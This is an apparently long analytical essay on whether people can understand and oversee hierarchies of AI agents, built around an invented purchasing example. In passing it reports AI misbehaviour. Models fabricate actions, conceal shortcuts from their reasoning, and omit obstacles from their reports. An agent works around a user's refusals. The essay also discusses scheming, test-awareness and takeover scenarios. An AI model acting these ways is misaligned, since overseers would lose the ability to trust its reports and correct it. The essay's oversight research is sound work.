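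His two examples of failure show what managers still have to understand. Barings, a 230-year-old bank, collapsed in 1995 after a trader, Nick Leeson, hid enormous losses. He controlled both the trading and the office that recorded it, and it wasn't clear who was supposed to supervise him. The inquiry found that managers had failed to understand the activity they had delegated, to separate the two jobs, and to act on warnings, but it didn't object to delegation itself. Boeing let suppliers around the world build large sections of its 787 airliner and lost much of its ability to see problems and fix them at their source. The aircraft was nearly three years late and billions of dollars over budget.

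Neither group of managers needed to know every trade or every rivet. Spinellis thinks a company that outsources work has to keep enough expertise to specify the work, judge its quality, fit it together with everything else and replace the supplier. That still takes a fair amount of understanding, mostly of how the work connects to the rest of the business.

Managers also have help that an overseer of agents may lack. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and correct him if he doesn't. Over the years the subordinate also picks up a great deal that nobody wrote down. An agent can answer the same question fluently, but the conversation may not change how it acts. Spinellis adds that an agent can repeat a small misunderstanding thousands of times before anyone notices, and that it is less likely than a conscientious employee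 to object to an absurd instruction. A human buyer who suddenly had no time to check the order book would probably have complained.

For these reasons Spinellis would delegate to agents only work that is limited in scope, that people can observe and undo, and whose results they can check objectively. Buying toner meets all these conditions. The company can count duplicates, send back the extra boxes, and manage that branch much as it would manage a human department, without anyone understanding it deeply. Buying laboratory chemicals does not meet them if suppliers won't take the chemicals back and the laboratory has nowhere safe to store a second drum of solvent.

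## Whether AI reports and shared work can supply understanding

The branch that buys laboratory chemicals needs an overseer who understands it, because the company may be unable to undo a bad order. She has time to read too few of its decisions to understand it from them, and most of what she knows about the rest comes from AI systems that summarise the records and answer her questions. Suppose one of these systems, an AI investigator, tells her that duplicate orders doubled in the bad week because a second-level agent shortened a deadline and the agents below it stopped checking the order book. If the investigator is right and generally reliable, she can know this from being told, but many philosophers deny that she can come to *understand* it that way.

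### Why being told might not be enough

Philosophers call learning from what others say *testimony*. In the 1980s Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy, argued that testimony passes on knowledge but does not pass on understanding in the same way. *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* (Grimm 2019) explains his reasoning that a hearer can know that things are connected without seeing how, like a student who accepts every step of a proof on trust. Burnyeat says that seeing the connections is "something one can only do for oneself". Linda Zagzebski agrees that a good teacher can at best recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope that the student acquires it. Alison Hills reaches a similar conclusion by treating understanding as a set of abilities. She thinks words alone are rarely enough to pass on any ability, just as hardly anyone learns to swim from a textbook.

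Testimony passes on knowledge even though hearers must form their own beliefs, as Allan Hazlett points out in a reply that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. So the fact that people must see connections for themselves doesn't show that testimony can't pass on understanding. The argument has to be about how much work is left to the hearer. Grimm compares handing someone a corkscrew with handing her its parts, where the more she has to assemble, the less it seems that anyone has given her a corkscrew.

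Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, replies that how much work understanding takes depends on the hearer. An experienced boxer may understand how to beat a left-handed opponent as soon as someone tells her to counter the left hand instead of the right. The new information "slots in" among connections she already grasped, while a beginner would have to think hard or practise. In Grimm's everyday example, a voice at Paddington Station announced that a passenger's illness had delayed the train, and everyone on the platform understood why they were waiting. Grimm adds that knowledge needs preparation too, because a person who has never heard of allophones learns nothing from the sentence "phonemes can take variant allophones".

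Grimm accepts the objection that the people on the platform understood very little, but answers that they still gained some understanding, just as someone who passes on a mild case of flu has still passed on the flu. That may settle how to use the word "understand", but an overseer needs to understand more than that. Boyd concedes that people usually can't acquire an understanding of a whole subject by being told about it. The dispute over what counts as transmission continues. Malfatti (2020), in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, criticised three arguments for the traditional view, and Gilbertson (2020), in *Understanding by Testimony*, replied that Malfatti had given no positive argument for the opposite view.

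Two overseers could learn different amounts from the investigator's sentence. The first has worked with the purchasing system for a year and knows that a check takes time and that nobody enforces it. She sees at once that the chemicals branch will have the same trouble if its deadline moves. The second started on Monday. Much like the boy who heard the fire chief's explanation, she learns the cause but has little grasp of how it led to the trouble. The report therefore gives the company understanding only when the overseer reading it already understands most of what it describes.

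Some reports help more than others. Malfatti (2019) suggests in *On Understanding and Testimony* that we understand something when it fits with our other beliefs. It can fail to fit because we couldn't have expected it, because it contradicts something we believe, or because it connects to nothing else. The doubled count contradicts the overseer's belief that the agents always check the order book. If the investigator told her only that a deadline had changed, the contradiction would remain, because she wouldn't know that the agents had stopped checking.

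A false report can fit an overseer's existing beliefs even better than a true one. If the investigator wrongly blamed a supplier for confirming every order twice, the overseer could go on believing that the agents check the book.

### Learning from a source that may not understand

It's controversial whether an AI system understands anything, but the overseer may not need to settle that. Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, imagines Lilith, a science teacher who privately denies that people are warming the planet. She bases her lessons on Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, explains the material well, and answers questions correctly. Malfatti concludes that Lilith understands the *theory* of man-made climate change but not climate change itself. Her students, who believe what she teaches, can come to understand both. A speaker can therefore give others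 an understanding she lacks, provided she understands the theory she is explaining.

Jennifer Lackey used a similar teacher to argue that people can gain knowledge from someone who doesn't have it. Her critics answered that somebody earlier in the chain did have it, such as the scientists whose work the teacher had read. That answer doesn't apply to the investigator's report, because nobody had understood the bad week before the investigator wrote it. The investigator had only the records, so the overseer has to judge how well it used them.

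### Questioning the investigator

She could first ask what would happen if the check became compulsory while the deadline stayed short. The investigator answers that duplicates would return to normal but agents would compare prices only half as often. If she can only repeat this answer, it helps her no more than another line on her dashboard would. She could collect answers to a hundred such what-if questions and still be unable to work out the answer to a new one.

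She gets more from the exchange if she predicts the answer before she reads it. Suppose she expected duplicates to fall and nothing else to change. The change in price comparisons surprises her, she asks why, and she learns that both steps draw on the same few minutes. Next time she can work out what will happen to a third step that takes time, such as reading a supplier's safety sheet.

The investigator's fluency is no evidence that its answer is right, so she also has to test it. The usual 1,111 duplicates a day come to about 11 for each bottom-level team. In the bad week, the ten teams with the short deadline place all the extra duplicates, which brings each of them to about 122. She picks five of the ten by lottery and makes the check compulsory for them. If the investigator is right, duplicates will fall to about 11 a day for each of those five teams and stay near 122 for each of the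 others. If the supplier is to blame, the two groups will have similar counts. She also counts price comparisons, because the investigator made a prediction about those. She can safely run this test with gloves, but with solvents she might have to rely on a simulation.

Questions about unfamiliar changes are the most informative. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other uses Newton's equation, ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. People would favour the first program if they judged understanding by test results, and the second if they judged it by how the program works. An investigator that worked like the look-up table might diagnose past faults very well but be useless when an agent did something new. The overseer could discover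 this only by asking about something the table didn't cover.

An overseer who questions agents has to know what to ask, however good their answers are. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher who asks an agent to investigate overnight why a prompting technique helps on some tests and not on others. By morning the agent has processed more than 120 papers, run 46 experiments and written 166 reports. It has also narrowed six families of models to two and chosen a scoring threshold that discards partially correct answers. Both choices affect what the findings mean, but the researcher has no reason to ask about a threshold she doesn't know exists.

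### Tools that search the records

Several tools are designed to bring such things to a person's attention. The transcript of one agent's work can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*. Docent, made by the research organisation Transluce, uses AI models to search, cluster and summarise large collections of transcripts. An investigation, as Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes it, starts with a question from the user, such as why a new version of a model does worse than the old one. The tool selects runs by recorded data such as their scores, and an AI model reads the transcripts and notes what went wrong in each. The tool then groups these notes into common causes, and can keep splitting the groups until the causes are specific enough for a developer to act on. The final report cites the runs behind every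 claim, and a "reading plan" records the steps of the investigation.

CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, has already built AI tools for reading transcripts and used them to find cases where models had cheated on its tests, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

In the purchasing case, Docent's usual method could miss the fault. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains that in a typical search, a model evaluates each transcript independently. No single transcript shows that an order is a duplicate, so the model could miss the duplicates, as the overseer did. A database query for items that two agents bought in the same week would find the pairs immediately, but a person or an AI model has to think of running it, and then look one level up to find out why the checks stopped.

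The AI that reports on a system may itself be a hierarchy of agents. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a tool in which an orchestrator agent works with a scout that forms hypotheses and an investigator that explores the records. An overseer who relies on such a tool also has to oversee its three agents.

Citations help her do that. Suppose the report cites 900 orders in which an agent skipped the check. She opens 20 of them at random, which takes 40 minutes at her usual pace, and all 20 support the claim. She can then be 95% confident that at least 86% of the 900 do, because if the share were lower, all 20 would support it less than 5% of the time. If she opens 60 and they all support the claim, she can be equally confident that at least 95% of the 900 do. Neither sample covers skipped checks that the tool missed, so she should also sample orders that it *didn't* cite. Transluce also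 warns that a step can cite only what it received directly, not what earlier steps cited. If the last step worked from summaries, she has to trace its claims back through the reading plan. The tool in *Transect* (2026) makes tracing easier by putting events on a timeline that links to the original transcript.

There is less evidence about what people come to understand with such tools. Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who use agents, and all of them had trouble recovering what an agent had decided and why. One spent 30 to 60 minutes making sense of runs that lasted at most 30 minutes. Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, which shows a run as a tree of the directions an agent pursued or dropped. Fourteen people each reviewed one long run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat window. They reported that the agent's decisions were clearer and the work less of a strain with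 Atlas. These are people's own judgments of how well they understood, and people often overrate their understanding.

*AgentGUI* (2026) tested eight people on what agents had done. For each run, they answered 14 or 15 questions, such as how the agent had spent its time, what it had produced and which commands it had run. They got 93% right with the new interface and 80% with an existing one. That is a real improvement, but the group was very small. The answers to such questions are also mostly in the record, so someone could get them all right without being able to say what the agent would have done under a different instruction.

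### Whether an AI's own account can be relied on

An overseer reads an investigator's report, which is based on what the agents wrote about their own work. Either account can be wrong. In 2025 Transluce used Docent to study the tendency of OpenAI's model o3 to make up actions, such as claiming to have run code when it had no tool to run it.

Training can make an account less informative without anyone intending it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall didn't show that it took fewer. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

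If the purchasing agents ran on a model with this training, an investigator that searched their reasoning for phrases like "no time to check" would find far fewer of them, and the overseer would conclude that the problem was going away. She would do better to have the order book's software record each time an agent compares an order with it, because that record doesn't depend on what the agent writes in its reasoning.

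A report that leaves things out can mislead its reader even when every sentence is true. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

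Investigating agents run into obstacles too. Suppose one can't open the records of the chemicals branch and doesn't mention this. Its report that it found no skipped checks there is true, but the overseer will take it to mean that none were skipped. She can instruct the agent to list every record it failed to open, and she can compare the number of records it read with the number that exist.

Reid and colleagues also warn that messages between agents may drift into forms that people can't read. If that happens, she could open the passage the investigator cited and still be unable to tell whether it supports the claim.

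### False reports and simplified ones

On a factive view, the overseer can't understand the bad week if her central beliefs about it are false, so a made-up report gives her no understanding, even if it is coherent. An omission is harder to classify. If the investigator never mentions the chemicals branch, all her beliefs may still be true, and she understands part of what happened. But she makes a mistake if she infers from the omission that the chemicals branch is fine.

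A non-factive view allows for useful simplifications. The investigator might write that agents drop the check whenever they have less than 20 minutes. This may be false of a few agents and still give her the right answer to nearly every question about deadlines. But someone who holds this view needs another way to exclude a report that is simply wrong. Malfatti tries to explain what is wrong with Lilith without appealing to truth, and finds two faults. Lilith knows of a theory that is better supported than her own and can't show why hers is preferable. She also disagrees with the experts without being one.

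The first test works well for an overseer who has heard about the deadline from one investigator and about the supplier from another. If she can't say why one explanation is better, she doesn't yet understand what happened, even if she has picked the right one. But the test would be easier to pass if an investigator left out the supplier, because she would then have no rival explanation to answer. The second test is weak if her experts are three investigators running on the same model, since they may all make the same mistake. A non-factivist therefore has to require that the explanation also fit evidence from outside the reports, as Catherine Elgin does. In practice, an overseer who held either view would go to her ten teams and the order book's own records. The two views differ mainly on the 20-minute rule, and a factivist can accept that rule too if she knows it's a simplification.

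### Who has to understand

The overseer may not have to understand everything herself. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and none had all the evidence for its result. Hardwig argued that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows something that no member does. He later stressed that such teams depend on their members' honesty as well as their competence. Physicists who fake data risk their careers, a deterrent that doesn't apply to an AI investigator.

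Philosophers have since asked the same question about understanding. Boyd's *Group Understanding* compares a deflationary account, on which a group understands something if most or all of its members do, with an inflationary one, on which the group may understand something its members don't. Sven Delarivière's *Collective Understanding* (2020) ties understanding to abilities, so a group can count as understanding when it has the relevant abilities as an organised whole. Chen and colleagues apply the idea to people who use AI. They distinguish whether a chatbot understands logic problems with a person's help from whether the two understand them "as a unit". In the second case, neither the person nor the chatbot has to understand the problems individually. This extends Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's view of a scientist and her model.

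By this standard, the overseer and the investigator could understand the purchasing system together. The investigator can find every pair of duplicate orders in a day's records. The overseer knows that the laboratory has nowhere to store a second drum of solvent, a fact nobody wrote down. Together they can work out, as neither could alone, that the chemicals branch should keep its long deadline even if deliveries come late.

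But the same description would cover an overseer who types in questions and forwards the answers. One test is whether a clerk in her place, working with the same AI investigator, could answer what-if questions just as well. If so, the understanding is the investigator's, and she doesn't share in it. Checkerboards and equations don't raise this problem, because they do nothing until a scientist uses them. An investigator can choose what to look for, draw the conclusion and recommend a correction while the overseer watches.

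A person and a machine that understand a system only together could satisfy some demands for human oversight but not others. Sterz and colleagues require the overseer to have sufficient knowledge when making a decision, and a good tool could supply much of that. Gaube and colleagues expect people to divide the work of oversight among themselves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is stricter and requires at least one person to have the understanding, so understanding that a person has only in combination with a machine doesn't meet it. Article 14 of the AI Act likewise requires understanding from the people who oversee a system. They may presumably use tools to get it, but a company that relied on a clerk with a good investigative tool would struggle to show that its overseer met this requirement.

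There's also a practical reason for her to understand some of the system herself. If the investigator runs on the same model as the purchasing agents, whatever misleads them may mislead it at the same time, and she would then have to notice the problem.

### Deferring to AIs instead

A more radical proposal is to make sure that the AIs deserve trust instead of trying to understand them. Ryan Greenblatt makes this case in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, mainly for the development of powerful AI. Full deference there would mean letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing risks and deciding on strategy. He argues that as AIs become more capable, refusing to defer to them becomes less competitive and less feasible, and that at some point people also lose the ability to contain an AI that is working against them. If there is no time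 to make the process safer, deferring may be the best option left.

Greenblatt thinks the AIs must not be *scheming* (secretly working against the people who rely on them) and must do good work on tasks whose results nobody can easily check. He would first rule out anything that makes tests misleading, such as AIs behaving differently when they recognise a test, and then judge the AIs by how they behave. He would choose AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker ones are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. They don't have to be perfect, since they would work on making the next generation more trustworthy. Given a good start and a lead of about a month over other dangers, he tentatively puts their chance of managing the risks at over 90%.

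People can also defer one task at a time. The purchasing company might plant 300 faults in a simulated hierarchy and ask the investigator to diagnose them. If the investigator gets all 300 right, the company can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of faults like those. The overseer could then act on its diagnoses without understanding them. She would have knowledge from a reliable source but little understanding, and that may be all the company needs when buying toner. She would learn much less from the test about kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant.

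Greenblatt acknowledges that deferring in a rush carries huge risks, that more time would be far better, and that nobody really knows how trustworthy the first AIs have to be. He also mostly sets scheming aside in his proposal as a separate problem, though he thinks it is a large part of the difficulty.

Others doubt the plan even if no AI is scheming. John Wentworth argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that a more likely failure is that AIs produce plausible but wrong solutions to safety problems, and people accept them because they can't tell the difference. Tests help only if somebody can recognise a right answer, and Greenblatt agrees that this is hardest for the tasks that matter most. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people to work and make decisions.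 If AIs take over those roles one at a time, people could lose their influence without any single AI having betrayed them.

Deference also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. An overseer who accepts diagnoses she can't follow is like Herbert, the personnel manager who had good grounds to trust a biased hiring system. If he wasn't accountable for its discrimination, she may not be accountable for the second drum of solvent. The people who decided to trust the investigator might be accountable, if they knew enough about its limits to be blamed for ignoring them. Greenblatt wants some group of people to keep control of AIs and be able to correct them, and those people would have to understand enough to notice when the AIs needed correcting.

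## How to test whether an overseer understands

Asking an overseer whether she understands her agents is the easiest test for a company to run, but she may overrate her understanding, as people tend to do when judging how well they know how things work.

### Why her own word isn't enough

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener, and wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They then tried a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could answer, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. In several versions of the experiment, people rated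 their understanding lower after trying to explain than before.

People overrated their understanding of how mechanisms work more than their knowledge of facts (capital cities), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta). Later studies found that experts, as well as novices, overrated their understanding.

One possible reason, discussed in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Another, from *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, is that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. The overseer in the purchasing case could make both mistakes, because she can reset deadlines and halt branches, and she has an AI investigator that answers her questions.

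People who work with AI agents may well overrate their understanding too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, 24.3% partly, and 0.9% not at all. Yet almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding.

Survey respondents chose from fixed options and interviewees used their own words, and Salerno and colleagues warn that the two sets of answers aren't directly comparable. So we can't conclude from them that people tick "full" on a form and admit the gaps once they have to talk.

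In the survey, 62.6% of the 115 respondents said they sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, so at least 41 must have expressed this doubt while also claiming full understanding. Both answers can be true, because someone can know how an agent works in general and still distrust its reports. But an overseer needs more than this general understanding. One interviewee had refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex. After a while it stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Before refusing, this person would have needed to know what Codex would do if its requests were refused.

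### Understanding and evidence of it

It is better to test what the overseer can do. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers who test AI systems often leave it unclear whether good performance *is* understanding or only evidence of it. The distinction matters for their two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP uses a table of measurements, and EQUATION uses Newton's equation.

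Under what Chen and colleagues call a model-based account, LOOK-UP's slightly higher score is only indirect evidence of what it contains. It contains only a list of numbers, whereas EQUATION contains the relationship between time and distance, d = ½*gt*².

On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do. Such an account doesn't have to favour the program with the higher score, because an ability extends beyond any one test. Suppose LOOK-UP's table has entries only for whole seconds. If asked how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres.

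Philosophers disagree in a similar way about human understanding. For Alison Hills and Petri Ylikoski, an overseer's ability to answer new questions is a large part of her understanding, or all of it, while for Finnur Dellsén it would be evidence that she has grasped an accurate model. A company doesn't have to settle this disagreement. It can't observe her thinking directly, so on either view it has to ask her about cases she hasn't seen before.

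The two views differ more over how much a good score proves. Chen and colleagues mention a program trained on taxi journeys that predicted routes well, although the map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. On a model-based account, an overseer with a good score could have an equally wrong picture of her agents in areas the questions didn't cover. An ability-based account has a similar problem, because a few right answers don't show how far the ability extends.

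### Six abilities and three levels

"Answering new questions" covers several different skills. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) sorts the abilities that matter for understanding an AI system into six clusters. For each cluster, the table gives an example from the purchasing case and the account of understanding that a test of those abilities seems to fit best.

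| Ability | What the overseer can do | Account it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Read the figure on her dashboard as a count of duplicate orders | Propositional knowledge |
| Assessing | Tell that the count is too high | Propositional knowledge, plus a standard to judge by |
| Predicting | Forecast tomorrow's count | None in particular |
| Intervening | Find a change that will bring the count down | Interventionism |
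| Explaining | Trace the count to the skipped check and the deadline | Understanding-why |
| Designing | Specify a purchasing system that wouldn't have this fault | Objectual understanding |

Speith and colleagues arrange the clusters as a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom, designing at the top, and intervening and explaining side by side. The order is only a tendency, because a person might be able to explain how a system reached its answer without knowing enough about the subject to judge whether the answer was good.

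Predicting doesn't match any particular account of understanding, because people can learn to do it just by watching inputs and outputs, as the overseer did with her dashboard. Speith and colleagues note that predicting involves reasoning forward from conditions to results, while intervening involves starting from the desired result and working back to a change that would produce it.

The ability at the top of the pyramid is designing, which means being able to specify the parts of a system and how they work together. Speith and colleagues don't think that training a neural network counts, so by their standard even the engineers who built the AI agents can't design them. The engineers may still be able to design the arrangement of deadlines and checks around the agents, which failed in the bad week.

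Mica Endsley's account of *situation awareness* comes from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines. It has three levels:

1. Perception: the overseer sees that the count has doubled.
2. Comprehension: she realises that agents are buying things that other agents have already bought.
3. Projection: she expects about 1,111 extra duplicates again tomorrow.

These levels suit the duty to notice trouble, because they concern what is happening and where it is heading. But she could reach the third level and still not know what would happen if she restored the deadline, so testing only situation awareness wouldn't show whether she could choose a correction.

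The philosopher Maya Krishnan thinks that researchers should measure what they actually want, such as fairness, instead of trying to define understanding. A company could likewise count its losses and ignore what its overseer understands. Speith and colleagues reply that people want many different things from AI systems, that the same few abilities help with most of them, and that naming these abilities clarifies how understanding is supposed to help. A more practical objection to counting losses is that serious faults are rare, so low losses over a quiet year are little evidence of how the overseer would handle one.

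### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested several of these abilities by asking people about simple AI models. Speith and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues, in which participants predicted how a model would classify new cases. Piltaver and colleagues (2014) gave people a decision tree and asked them to work out its answer for a given input, and to identify which values would have to change to change the answer. The second task is closer to intervening.

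A more recent study, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses with help from AI. Half used an agent that edited their code. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Afterwards the students answered up to 12 questions about their own code, seeing only a few extracts of it. Half of the questions tested what they remembered. The rest showed an extract and asked what it was for, or how the game would behave if the extract were changed, for instance if a loop skipped the last row of the board.

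The students with the agent built more accurate games and did much worse on the questions overall, but the groups did not clearly differ on the what-if questions. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their program behaves, though not what is in the code. The second explanation would be good news for overseers, who have to predict behaviour and seldom need to read code. But each student had at most three what-if questions, and anyone who knew the programming languages could probably have answered them from the extract alone.

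In the final task, all the students extended their games with help only from the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well, even though the students who had used the agent started with better code. A statistical analysis suggests that these students' weaker understanding cancelled that advantage.

How students reviewed the agent's work may also have affected their scores. The seven who accepted its changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who sometimes accepted changes just by typing their next request averaged 62%. The first group also knew more about web programming beforehand, so the difference may have little to do with reviewing.

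Students who rated their own understanding higher tended to score higher. Self-ratings may therefore help a company compare candidates, even if they don't show how much each candidate understands.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio. Half could use a chat-based AI assistant, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if they asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

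According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. The score gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code and why. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

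In these studies, debugging questions come closest to testing understanding-why, and they test a skill close to the one an overseer needs when the number of duplicates doubles. The questions about Trio's concepts fit objectual understanding better, because they concern how the parts of a whole subject relate to each other.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had used it:

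| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
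| Had the AI debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the developers without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Perhaps the developers who asked about concepts would have learned more anyway.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several other trials, which found different overall effects of AI use. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant and found that it raised their later scores without it by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted at least a week. Liu and colleagues, in trials with 1,222 people in total, found that AI help improved people's work at the time but harmed their later work without it. In both cases, the effect varied with how people used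 the AI. The gains in Contractor and Reyes's trial went mainly to people who asked for explanations, and the harm in Liu and colleagues' trials fell mainly on people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Participants again chose how to use the AI, so this evidence is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that an overseer learns more from her investigator if she predicts its answer before she reads it.

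These studies measured how well people understood a program or a library after an hour or so. None of them tested understanding of a hierarchy of agents. There is much less to understand in a program or library than in such a hierarchy, and it usually stays the same from one day to the next.

### Whether not understanding can be a good bargain

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, has helped to popularise the term *cognitive debt* for the understanding teams lose when they build software faster than they can follow it. Programmers already used the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that make it harder to change later. Storey places cognitive debt in the developers' minds, drawing on Peter Naur's idea that a program is a theory its programmers hold. By the seventh or eighth week of a course she taught, one team of students could no longer make simple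 changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but when Storey talked it through with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together.

Storey suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before a team releases it. She also lists warning signs, such as people hesitating to change anything, or relying on one or two colleagues who still know how the system works. These signs are easy to look for, but a team that wrongly believes it understands its system won't hesitate to change it, so the worst cases may show no signs.

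Others think that working faster can justify not understanding the code. One student in Balepur and colleagues' study asked what the point of learning all this was if the AI could build it. The tradeoff makes sense when the speed gained outweighs the problems that not understanding the code causes later, and somebody who builds a website for fun and deletes it a month later never faces those problems. Balepur and colleagues accept that speed may be enough for such projects. A company can also wait until it needs to understand old code, then ask an agent to explain or rewrite it.

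This seems right for work that nobody will have to change in a hurry or answer for. Putting off understanding is riskier for an overseer, because a fault in the chemicals branch would need her attention before she could catch up. She also needs to know how much she doesn't yet understand, and the illusion of explanatory depth suggests that people usually underestimate this.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission for 2027 to come with a video of an author explaining the work. Its programme committee thinks AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Rozenblit and Keil's results suggest that making the video may also show some authors what they don't understand. But an author could read out an AI-written script. Speith and colleagues recommend catching this kind of parroting by asking people to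 rephrase an explanation or predict what would happen in a range of changed cases.

### Five questions for the overseer

Suppose the company tests its overseer during the bad week, after she has learned about the shortened deadline but before anyone has corrected it. Ten teams are working to that deadline, and each places about 122 duplicate orders a day instead of the usual 11. An engineer writes five yes-or-no what-if questions, and the overseer writes down how likely she thinks a "yes" is for each. The true answers, like everything else in the example, are invented.

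| | Change | Question | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restore the old deadline for a team | Will it place fewer than 20 duplicates a day? | Yes |
| 2 | Keep the short deadline and make the order-book check compulsory | Will the team compare prices much less often? | Yes |
| 3 | In another branch, keep the deadline and double each agent's work | Will a team there place more than 20 duplicates a day? | Yes |
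| 4 | Have teams in a normal branch buy gloves from a new supplier | Will their duplicates change by more than a fifth? | No |
| 5 | Give the chemicals branch the short deadline | Will agents there stop reading safety sheets? | No |

Anyone who has read the cause on a dashboard can answer question 1. Questions 2 and 3 fit Hills's account of understanding-why, because the overseer must see that the deadline has its effect by leaving too little time, and apply that to a new case. Question 4 tests whether she knows what *doesn't* depend on what, which Dellsén counts as part of understanding a whole system.

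Question 5 distinguishes between two lessons she might have drawn from the bad week. The ordering software won't release an order until the agent enters the storage temperature from the chemical's safety sheet. She will answer "yes" if she learned that hurried agents skip steps, and "no" if she learned that they skip only the steps nobody enforces.

The company can find the true answers to the first four questions by running a trial. It picks three of the ten hurried teams at random and restores their deadline, requires the check for three others, and leaves four as they are for comparison. One day is enough for question 1 because 11 and 122 are so far apart, but leaving the four teams as they are for that day results in about 444 extra duplicate orders.

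Question 4 needs more data. A normal team places about 55 duplicates in a five-day week. If duplicates occur independently, that count varies by about 7 either way, so chance alone would move it more than a fifth away from 55 in about one week in eight. The combined count for ten teams would hardly ever move that far from its average, in percentage terms, so the company should change the supplier for a whole branch.

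It can test question 5 by running copies of the agents in a simulation with invented suppliers, but it shouldn't try this on real chemicals. The agents may behave differently if they recognise that they are in a simulation, so it is sensible to make the first four changes there as well. If the simulation doesn't reproduce the results of the live trials, nobody should trust its result for question 5.

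The overseer has to record her predictions before any of these trials begin, because once she has seen the agents cut back on price comparisons, she could easily believe she expected it. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends preregistration, in which scientists record their predictions and methods before they see the data, to expose gaps in their own understanding.

**Scoring.** The company can use the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. It counts "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, squares the difference between the overseer's probability and the result, and averages the squares. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Exaggerating her confidence makes the overseer's expected score worse. If she thinks a "yes" is 70% likely and writes 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she writes 100%, it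 is 0.30.

Here is how three people might do:

| Question (true answer) | Understands the system | Knows the cause, admits the rest is a guess | Knows the cause, feels sure of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (yes) | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 (yes) | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 (yes) | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 4 (no) | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 5 (no) | 20% | 50% | 90% |
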